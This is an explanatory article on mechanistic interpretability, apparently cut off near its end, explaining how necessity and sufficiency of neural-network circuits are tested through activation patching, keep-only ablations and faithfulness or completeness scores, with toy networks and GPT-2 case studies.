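# Sufficiency tests for features and circuits in neural networks, and how they complement ablation

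## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a part of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers do this largely by altering something in a network, running it, and seeing whether a behavior changes. Such experiments can show that a part is necessary for a behavior, meaning that the behavior disappears without it, or sufficient, meaning that the part brings the behavior about. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, observe that researchers often verify a claimed mechanism by removing or altering it inside the full network, which tests necessity but not sufficiency.

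### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If h(n) is the stream after layer n, then

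h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output of layer n + feed-forward output of layer n.

The attention output comes from several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's by adding its own vector to the stream. The feed-forward output comes from neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of being the next token.

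An activation is the value of one of these quantities (a neuron's number, a head's output vector, or the stream itself) on a particular input. Activations vary with the input, while a trained network's weights stay fixed. A component is any part that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or a connection between two parts. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can easily replace one term and leave the others in place. But components in later layers take their input from the altered stream, so their activations also change unless the experimenter freezes them.

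A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a behavior. The rest of the network is its complement. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information.

The word "feature" is less settled. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four uses: single neurons, directions in activation space, the nodes of a circuit, and the elements of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns (an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions). All four uses are also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the feature as vehicle, the pattern inside the network that takes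 part in the computation, from the feature as content, what the pattern stands for, such as the fact that a name has occurred twice.

Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and "causally relevant" to it. But a part can be causally relevant by being necessary, sufficient, or both. It is safer to start by using "feature" neutrally, to mean a candidate unit of what a network represents or computes, and to leave open which causal test it must pass.

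### A standard test case: the indirect object

Several of the best-known experiments on circuits use one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names that have occurred, dropping the one that occurred twice, and giving the one that remains. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network does anything similar. Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

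They scored the network using, among other measures, the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer ("Mary") minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("John"). This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means that the network makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favor this measure partly because it filters out irrelevant effects, such as a component raising the logits of all names equally. They also warn that it can produce a false positive when the network gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one, because damage that evens out the network's predictions will then improve the logit difference without restoring anything.

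Experiments on the task usually compare two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy altered so that it does not. One way to corrupt the sentence above is to make Mary the giver in the second clause, which changes the right answer to "John". Another is to use three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), so that no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that an experiment only detects components that are sensitive to the difference between the two prompts. A component that represents "a name comes next" behaves the same way on both, so the comparison will miss it even if the network depends on it heavily.

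Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task, and the experimenter must choose that value. It could be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on some other input. Zero is arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues note, because later components may depend on the component's usual average as a constant. To use an average, the experimenter must also choose which inputs to average over. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

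### The two criteria

A component is *necessary* for a behavior on a given input if the network shows the behavior on that input but would not have shown it with the component ablated. A component is *sufficient* for a behavior if, against a stated background in which the behavior is absent, activating the component produces the behavior. Both claims are counterfactual, meaning they compare what happened with what would have happened under some change.

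Philosophers and statisticians worked on such claims long before anyone applied them to transformers. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the usual practice in interpretability back to David Lewis's analysis of causal dependence from 1973. On that analysis an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn the two halves into separate quantities. For a possible cause X and an effect Y:

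- The probability of necessity is the probability that Y would have been absent without X, given that X and Y were in fact both present.
- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that Y would have appeared with X, given that X and Y were in fact both absent.

The two probabilities are conditioned on different cases. In a lawsuit over a toxic exposure, the court considers a person who was exposed and fell ill, and asks whether that person would have stayed healthy without the exposure. A regulator considers healthy people who were not exposed, and asks how many would fall ill if they were. Tian and Pearl state that neither probability is enough to determine the other. For a network, clean prompts correspond to the exposed patient and corrupted prompts to the healthy, unexposed people.

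Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Chang and Bergen give the two standard cases. A circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it is the only one that performs some suboperation of a behavior, because other parts of the network perform the rest. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere in the network is sufficient but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized network. In that network, one quantity determines whether a decision flips when a component's activation is replaced with one from another run, and a different quantity determines whether it flips when the component is ablated. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

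The definition of sufficiency specifies "against a stated background" because a component may be sufficient against one background but not another. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active, but they describe the test as copying the component's activation from a clean run into a corrupted one. These conditions differ because the rest of the network is fully active in a corrupted run, only on the wrong input, and may supply things that a silenced network would not. Chang and Bergen include the background in their definition. They call a circuit sufficient if it exhibits the behavior when added to some minimal subnetwork, which may be empty. They prefer a subnetwork whose behavior researchers already understand, such as one that predicts each next token from the current token alone.

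Whether a part counts as necessary or sufficient depends on the background, among other things. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated nervous systems constrained by wiring maps, treats sufficiency as relative to the simulator, the kind of intervention, the behavior measured, the distribution of inputs and even the search budget. For language models, a claim such as "head 9 is necessary" is incomplete unless it specifies the behavior, the set of inputs and the baseline, which is whatever replaces the parts that the experimenter has switched off.

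Researchers disagree about how hard these counterfactuals are to establish. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiment shows only an average effect over many prompts, whereas necessity concerns what would have happened on a specific input, and that such a claim needs a model of what is held fixed. Mueller is less concerned, because experimenters can set any activation in a network, which nobody can do with a patient. Mueller seems right about the mechanics, since experimenters can rerun the same prompt with and without a component. But they must still choose what value replaces the missing activation and whether later components can react to the change, and the objection from Joshi and colleagues stands on those points.

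### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difference concrete. It has three parts, A, B1 and B2, and its behavior requires two jobs. Part A does the first job. Either B1 or B2 does the second, and having both adds nothing. The network scores 1 when both jobs are done, 0.5 when one is, and 0 otherwise. Writing a, b1 and b2 for 1 if the part works and 0 if it does not,

score = ½·a + ½·max(b1, b2).

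The behavior counts as present only when the score is 1. In logical terms, the behavior needs A AND (B1 OR B2).

| Parts working | Score | Behavior present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | yes |
| A, B1 | 1 | yes |
| A, B2 | 1 | yes |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 | no |
| A | 0.5 | no |
| B1 or B2 alone | 0.5 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

Ablating one part at a time would mislead a researcher who cannot see the wiring. Removing A drops the score from 1 to 0.5, and the behavior is gone. Removing only B1 or only B2 leaves the score at 1, because the other still does the second job. The researcher would conclude that A is the mechanism and that B1 and B2 are irrelevant. But A alone scores 0.5 and does not produce the behavior, because nothing does the second job.

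Mueller illustrates the same trap with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, and the other way round, so by the simple counterfactual test neither rock broke the bottle. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, identify OR arrangements of this kind as a main reason why methods for finding circuits return incomplete ones. (How common such redundancy is in real models is a separate matter.)

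Whether a part is sufficient depends on which other parts are on. When A is on and both B parts are off, the score is 0.5, and switching on B1 raises it to 1, so B1 is sufficient. But when everything is off, switching on B1 raises the score only from 0 to 0.5, so B1 is not sufficient.

The toy network also shows that Tian and Pearl's two probabilities can differ. Suppose that across many inputs A always works and B2 works half the time, independently of the other parts. When B1 works and the behavior is present, the behavior would vanish without B1 exactly when B2 is off. B2 is off for half of these inputs, so B1's probability of necessity is 1/2. When B1 is off and the behavior is absent, B2 must be off too, and switching on B1 would always restore the behavior, so B1's probability of sufficiency is 1.

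If A also works only half the time, the probability of necessity is still 1/2, because A must have been working whenever the behavior was present. But with B1 off, the behavior is now absent in three of the four equally likely combinations of A and B2. Switching on B1 restores it in only one of those three, the one where A works and B2 does not. The probability of sufficiency therefore falls to 1/3, even though B1 itself has not changed.

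Whether a part counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the researcher's other choices. If a score of 0.5 counted as the behavior, A would no longer be necessary, and A alone would be sufficient. On a set of inputs where B2 always fails, B1 becomes necessary. If the researcher ablates A by replacing its activation with one from another prompt on which A does the same job, the behavior doesn't change and A appears unnecessary.

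### What hangs on the choice of criterion

If a feature must be a part whose removal destroys the behavior, A is a feature and B1 and B2 are not. If a feature must produce the behavior with everything else switched off, no single part of the toy network qualifies. If the rest of a working circuit may stay on, all three qualify. But an experimenter can meet this more lenient standard by forcing a component to a value it would never take by itself, which can produce the behavior by a route the network does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues call what such an experiment finds a control handle, and deny that it shows by itself what the network computes with. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defines a feature as something the model leverages in carrying out a task, which would also exclude such a handle.

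A developer who wants to delete a dangerous capability needs to know which parts the capability requires. If the developer deletes B1 because it passed a sufficiency test, the capability survives through B2. A researcher who wants to explain how the network succeeds needs more than a list of required parts, because that list can omit half the mechanism.

Mueller proposes counting a component if either ablating it harms the behavior or injecting it causes the behavior. This would include B1 and B2, but only if the experimenter injects them while A is working. In a run where all three parts are off, injecting B1 yields a score of 0.5, the behavior stays absent, and B1 fails both tests.

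## How is sufficiency tested?

A researcher can switch any part of the toy network on or off. Real networks have no such switches, but a researcher can save an activation from one run and write it into another. Most sufficiency tests are based on this technique, called activation patching. They differ in which prompt the network is running on and which components the researcher overwrites.

### Denoising and noising

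Denoising starts from a run in which the behavior is absent and looks for activations that bring it back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs. With "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
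2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output, which should favor "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the network answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, that component's clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer. A single component usually restores only part of the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda therefore rescale the logit difference so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

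In noising, the experimenter instead saves activations from the corrupted run, writes one of them into a run on the clean prompt, and checks whether the network stops answering "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda write that denoising finds activations that are "sufficient to restore" the behavior, while noising finds those that are "necessary to maintain" it. They add that denoising tends to detect too little and noising too much. For a first search, they therefore recommend prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

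In both procedures the experimenter overwrites only the chosen component and lets later components recompute. Much of the disagreement between tests comes from this recomputation.

### The keep-only test

In a keep-only test, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, ablates the whole complement, and checks whether the circuit still produces the behavior. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the output of such a run as

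f_C(x | C̄ = α),

where x is the input, C is the circuit, C̄ is its complement, and α is the list of values that the experimenter writes into the complement. The circuit passes if this output is close enough to that of the full network on the same input. (The choice of α can change the verdict, which is a subject of its own.)

*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, describes the procedure as the reverse of ordinary ablation, with everything set to zero except the proposed circuit. The study tested a candidate made only of attention components, a version with feed-forward components added, and the full proposed circuit. This shows whether the smaller candidates are already sufficient.

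A keep-only test needs controls because a network may produce the right token with almost nothing left in it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran the test on single predictions of a model built like GPT-2 small. At the position where the model makes its prediction, Oskin kept a small set of neurons and attention channels (single numbers inside a head) and set the others to zero. The kept components computed their activations from the remaining input, with no values copied from an intact run. On 12 percent of 150 predictions, the model gave the same token even when Oskin kept nothing at that position. Oskin set these predictions aside because they can't be attributed to any kept circuit.

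Oskin's search found a sufficient set for 115 of the remaining predictions, with a median size of 8 components out of 46,080. Eight components drawn at random never reproduced the token. The eight that contributed most to the token's logit reproduced it only 7 percent of the time, so ranking components by contribution is a poor way to find a jointly sufficient set. But the model still processed the rest of the sentence normally, and the kept attention channels could bring in ordinary values from earlier words. The result therefore shows that only about eight components need to be active at this one position, not that eight components could replace the model.

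### Four tests of the same circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) classifies these procedures by two choices. The first is whether to run the clean prompt and patch in corrupted activations, or run the corrupted prompt and patch in clean ones. The second is whether to patch the circuit or its complement.

| Test | Prompt | Patch | If the circuit is right, the behavior is | Criterion |
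| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate the circuit | clean | corrupted activations into the circuit | destroyed | necessity |
| Restore the circuit | corrupted | clean activations into the circuit | restored | sufficiency |
| Ablate the complement (keep-only) | clean | corrupted activations into the complement | maintained | sufficiency |
| Restore the complement | corrupted | clean activations into the complement | still absent | necessity |

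An experiment tests whether a circuit is sufficient when the circuit has clean activations and the rest of the network does not. The reverse arrangement tests whether the network can perform the task without the circuit.

Researchers often use "noising" as shorthand for a necessity test and "denoising" as shorthand for a sufficiency test, and Joshi and colleagues pair the terms this way when they recommend running both. The pairing is correct for components that receive the patch but reversed for a component left out of it. Noising one attention head tests whether that head is necessary, but noising every component except that head tests whether it is sufficient. Similarly, denoising everything except the head tests whether it is necessary, because the experiment shows whether the behavior can return without it.

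Miller and colleagues also classify the methods of seven earlier studies, all of which used a form of sufficiency test. Four, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object task, ablated the complement in a clean run. The other three restored components in a corrupted run.

Necessity and sufficiency tests can give very different estimates of a mechanism's size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the connections in four language models by their estimated importance for a task involving animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Ablating only the top 20 connections brought the score below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits that could produce the behavior by themselves were often large and spread out. This would be expected if many parts are each indispensable, since breaking any one of them stops the behavior but producing it takes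 them all.

Oskin found the opposite. Changing a prediction required removing a median of 13 components, while 8 were enough to produce it. Redundancy could explain this, but so could the different methods Oskin used to find the two sets. Oskin found the 13 by removing components in order of contribution until the answer changed, and the 8 through a search that discarded every component that wasn't needed.

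### Why the four tests can disagree

If an experimenter fixed the activation of every component, the four tests would reduce to two. Write Y(s, t) for the output when the circuit's activations come from prompt s and the complement's come from prompt t, and count the token vectors that enter the first layer as components too. Then:

- Ablating the circuit in a clean run gives Y(corrupted, clean), and so does restoring the complement in a corrupted run.
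- Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run gives Y(clean, corrupted), and so does ablating the complement in a clean run.

The prompt would no longer matter, because the experimenter would have set every value by hand.

The experimenter patches either the proposed circuit or the rest of the network and lets the other compute. A chain of two components shows the difference between these two tests. Suppose the input feeds an early component E, E feeds a late component L, L determines the output, and nothing else in the network matters. The true circuit is E and L together. A researcher might propose that circuit, or E alone, or L alone.

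| Proposed circuit | Ablate the circuit | Restore the circuit | Ablate the complement | Restore the complement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | behavior destroyed (pass) | restored (pass) | destroyed (fail) | restored (fail) |
| L | behavior destroyed (pass) | restored (pass) | destroyed (fail) | restored (fail) |
| E and L | behavior destroyed (pass) | restored (pass) | maintained (pass) | still absent (pass) |

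Patching only the circuit cannot distinguish these three proposals. If the experimenter restores E in a corrupted run, L receives a clean input and finishes the computation, even though L is outside the proposed circuit. If the experimenter restores L, the saved activation already contains the result of E's computation. Ablating the complement reveals the missing component in both cases. When L is held at its corrupted value, E's clean output has no effect, and when E is held at its corrupted value, L does not receive the input it needs.

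Miller and colleagues make the more general point that when an experimenter restores a circuit in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel through connections outside it. The keep-only test blocks those routes by patching corrupted values into every connection outside the circuit, so the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit. This makes it the stricter of the two sufficiency tests for a claim about a whole circuit.

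Fixing every other component would remove the disagreement but create a worse problem, because the test would measure only a component's direct contribution to the output, and most early components work through later ones. In the chain, an experimenter who corrupted E while holding L at its clean value would see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that E does nothing.

### What each direction detects

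Besides recomputation, the way components combine can make noising and denoising a single component give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, here called P, Q and R. P and Q feed R, and only R connects to the output. The experimenter patches one component at a time.

| Arrangement | Noising detects | Denoising detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R = P AND Q | P, Q and R | R only |
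| R = P OR Q | R only | P, Q and R |

In the AND arrangement, corrupting either P or Q switches R off, so noising detects both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. In the OR arrangement, restoring either one switches R on, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other keeps R on. Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for gates with any number of inputs, and add that corrupting and restoring both detect components whose effects are additive.

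Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a number on the gap. The noising effect is how far the output falls when the experimenter corrupts a component in a clean run. The denoising effect is how far it rises when the experimenter restores the component in a corrupted run. Subtracting one from the other gives

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted),

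where each Y is the output of one run. They call this difference the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. If the output is 1 when the behavior is present and 0 when it is absent, the interaction for P is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND arrangement and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR arrangement. It is 0 when effects add.

The gap between noising and denoising can be large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by noising effect and by denoising effect. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. They show that the interaction cannot grow as large when the two prompts produce similar activations. A study that uses very similar prompts may therefore find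 that noising and denoising agree, even if they do not agree for the mechanism in general.

The toy network from the previous section needs A AND (B1 OR B2), so it contains both arrangements. Its parts do not feed one another, so no part is recomputed when another changes, and the four tests reduce to two. If all three parts work in the clean run and none work in the corrupted run, the clean run scores 1 and the corrupted run scores 0. The behavior counts as present only at a score of 1.

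| Patched part or pair | Score after noising | Score after denoising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1, or B2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1, or A and B2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As described above, patching single parts shows that only A is necessary and that no part is sufficient alone. Noising B1 and B2 together destroys the behavior, so the network needs at least one of them. Denoising A together with either B1 or B2 restores the behavior. Hadad and colleagues would call A alone, or B1 and B2 together, a blocking set, meaning that no circuit made from the remaining parts can produce the behavior.

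Testing single parts reveals more if the researcher measures the score itself and not just whether the behavior is present. Denoising any one of the three raises the score from 0 to 0.5, so the test detects each part's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures in exploratory work because an all-or-nothing measure hides contributions that don't cross the threshold by themselves. The choice of measure also changes how A appears to combine with the other parts. A has an interaction of 1 under the all-or-nothing measure, like a component in an AND arrangement, but its interaction under the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, which means its effect is additive.

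Testing pairs or larger groups of components soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Most searches therefore patch one component at a time, even though this misses some components. Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for the indirect object task with three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda denoised single heads on the same task and scored them by logit difference, they detected only one of the three.

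### Why restoring one neuron can be enough

Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how a successful denoising experiment can mislead. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the network contributes to the completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

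Noising detects the whole mechanism (the vectors for both words, the head and the neuron), while denoising detects only the neuron. Restoring the head's output puts "Nobel" in the right place, but the word already there is still random, and the neuron requires both "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring "Peace" alone fails for the same reason. Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation was computed in a run in which both words and the head were intact.

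If an experimenter ran a keep-only test on "Nobel Peace", ablating everything but the neuron, the head would deliver a random word. The neuron would then not raise the logit of "Prize", so we should not conclude that it stores the phrase.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, which is a set of places that together carry all the information the rest of the computation needs. A circuit can have many cross-sections, and none has to include every part of the circuit. At the extreme, an experimenter who copies the entire residual stream after the last layer will always restore the answer but learn nothing about how the network computed it.

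The difference also shows up when the experimenter patches individual connections, so that each change reaches only one component (path patching). Restoring two connections at once is sufficient for "Prize": the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. But if the experimenter corrupts every connection outside a chosen set, that set must contain three, because the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean. The denoising experiment didn't require restoring that connection, because the head received a clean input and therefore passed a clean output to the neuron.

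### A case where the complement was hard to define

Even if the keep-only test is stricter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) chose a different test in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied how Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Their proposed circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb.

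To test sufficiency, they ran one sentence of each pair with the circuit's activations taken from the other, and measured the change in the model's preference between the two verbs. The logit difference originally averaged +3.48 in favor of the correct verb. Swapping in the circuit's activations brought it to −2.29, 83 percent of the way to a complete reversal at −3.48. To test necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, which reduced the logit difference to +0.76, a drop of 78 percent.

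Yao and colleagues say they did not rely on a keep-only test because a circuit's complement is hard to define, especially when the candidate is a single component. The complement of one attention head is nearly the entire model, including parts needed to process any sentence. They encountered this problem with the first feed-forward layer. Replacing its output at the subject with an average raised the model's prediction error on the verb by 0.82 nats (a unit of log probability), while doing the same in the sixth layer made almost no difference. A circuit may therefore fail without the first layer only because it lacks the input it needs.

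They solved this by limiting the keep-only test to a declared scope, which covered the second through thirteenth feed-forward layers at the subject's position, the one attention head, and the last two feed-forward layers at the verb's position. Within that scope, they replaced the activations of all neurons outside the circuit with values from randomly chosen sentences. When those sentences had a subject of the opposite grammatical number, the preference for the correct verb was +3.54, practically the same as in the untouched model.

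This limited test checks the choice of neurons more directly than the swap between paired sentences did. In the swap, the attention head alone scored 68 percent for sufficiency, because its output already carries what the neurons at the subject contributed. The head is a cross-section, much like the neuron in the Nobel example, so the full circuit's 83 percent is weak evidence that the ten earlier neurons are the right ones. In the limited test, any replaced neuron that carried the subject's number would have pushed the verb the wrong way. But the first feed-forward layer, which Yao and colleagues suspect constructs the number signal, kept running throughout, as did a second attention head that carries some of the same signal. The test therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient only with both of these running.

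## What do faithfulness and completeness scores measure?

A keep-only test produces a number, such as the circuit's logit difference when it runs by itself. Researchers then need a rule for deciding whether that number supports their claim about the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three such rules for their indirect object circuit, and many later papers adapt or dispute them.

### The three criteria of the indirect object study

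Write M for the full model, C for a circuit, and F(C) for the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit with a further set of components, K, taken out. Wang and colleagues ask for:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K inside C, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components.
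- Minimality: for every component v in C there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v makes a difference at least once K is gone.

Other researchers use the word "completeness" differently, so "knockout completeness" is a safer name for the second criterion.

Wang and colleagues motivate the completeness test with a model that runs two identical circuits, C1 and C2, in parallel and needs only one of them. C1 alone is perfectly faithful but omits C2. Removing K = C1 from both the proposed circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit is then empty while the model still performs the task through C2. The minimality test also allows a set K to be removed, because of the same redundancy. In a circuit that contains both C1 and C2, removing one component of C1 changes nothing while C2 is intact, but every component of C1 matters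 once C2 is removed.

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the full GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of F(M) = 3.56 on the task. Their proposed circuit of 26 attention heads scored 3.10, or 87 percent of that. They could not check knockout completeness in full, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Instead they chose K in three ways: at random, by taking a whole group of heads with the same job, and by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. Random sets and whole groups gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact circuit's score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues had no interpretation for them. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was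 low enough that some passed by changing the logit difference by only about 1 percent of F(M).

Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller, naive circuit. It left out the backup heads, which copy the right name only when the usual name movers are missing, and the negative name movers, which push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit they preferred. Tests on random sets and whole groups of heads were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. Part of the naive circuit's good faithfulness score may come from errors that cancel, since leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can offset leaving out heads that raise it.

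### Normalized faithfulness and removal completeness

A gap of 0.46 means little without knowing the scale of the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is any measure of performance and m(∅) is its value when every component is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with nothing left in it. Wang and colleagues' 87 percent is the plain ratio F(C)/F(M), which gives the circuit credit for whatever the fully ablated model scores. If the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the ablated model 1, the plain ratio is 75 percent and the normalized score is 67 percent.

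Marks and colleagues measure completeness by applying the same formula to the complement:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Removal completeness is a necessity test. Its ideal value is 0, which means the model shows none of the behavior once the circuit is removed.

Marks and colleagues tried both scores on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and compared circuits made of sparse autoencoder features with circuits made of neurons. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the feature circuits because they also contained error nodes, which carry whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, and each error node is an entire vector, while a neuron is one number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues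 also left the first two layers intact in every test, because components there mostly detect particular words, and the test sentences contained words that weren't in the data used to find the circuits.

Eliminating the model's performance on the task took far fewer parts than reproducing it. Ablating only a few features was enough, even with all the error nodes left in place, but with neurons it took hundreds. A handful of features could therefore have a near-perfect completeness score in this sense and still be far too few to produce the behavior.

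### One word for different properties

The toy network from the first section, in which the behavior needs A and at least one of B1 and B2, separates the two kinds of completeness. The full network scores 1 and the empty one scores 0, so raw and normalized scores are the same. For the circuit {A, B1}, the knockout test has four cases:

| Removed set K | Circuit without K | Full network without K | Gap |
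| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same calculation for two other circuits gives:

| Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Largest knockout gap (ideal 0) | Removal score (ideal 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

{A, B1} is perfectly faithful but not knockout complete, because the full network can use B2 when B1 is removed and the circuit cannot. Whether {A, B1} passes the removal test depends on how strictly one reads the score. With A and B1 gone, B2 still scores 0.5, which is too low to count as the behavior. A researcher who records only whether the behavior survives would therefore pass {A, B1}, but would also pass A alone, which is not sufficient.

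The top and bottom rows of the knockout table hold for any circuit. When K is empty, the knockout gap is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, the gap is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is the numerator of the removal score. Knockout completeness therefore includes both of the other tests as extreme cases, along with all the partial removals in between. In the toy network, if the researcher records only whether the behavior is present, only one of the four cases reveals B2, the partial removal that takes out B1 alone.

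The circuit {A, B1, B2} passes the faithfulness and completeness tests, but it is the whole network, which always passes them. Minimality is meant to rule out such trivial answers, but it doesn't here because B1 and B2 each matter once the other is removed, and A always matters. Both this circuit and {A, B1} are therefore minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition, and only stronger definitions would exclude the larger one.

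### Objections to the formulas

The toy network has the same scores as an example in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post by Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training program. They argue that Wang and colleagues' formulas often don't measure what the words "complete" and "minimal" suggest.

They first object that the criteria overlap. An unfaithful circuit automatically fails knockout completeness, since K may be empty, and the second score then adds nothing to the first. Comparing how much the circuit and the model each lose when K is removed might fix this, but it would count A alone as complete in the toy network, because the circuit {A} and the full network both lose 0.5 when A is removed. Niels and Iván also note that a relative version of the criterion passes clearly incomplete circuits.

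Another objection is that the criterion only tests removing parts from the circuit, not adding any. In one example, node A performs the task perfectly by itself, two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network sums all three outputs. The two extra nodes cancel when both are present, but if only one is present, the sum is wrong and the score is 0.

| Circuit | Score | Knockout complete? | Minimal? |
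| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | yes | yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | no | yes |
| A, −1, +1 | 1 | yes | yes |

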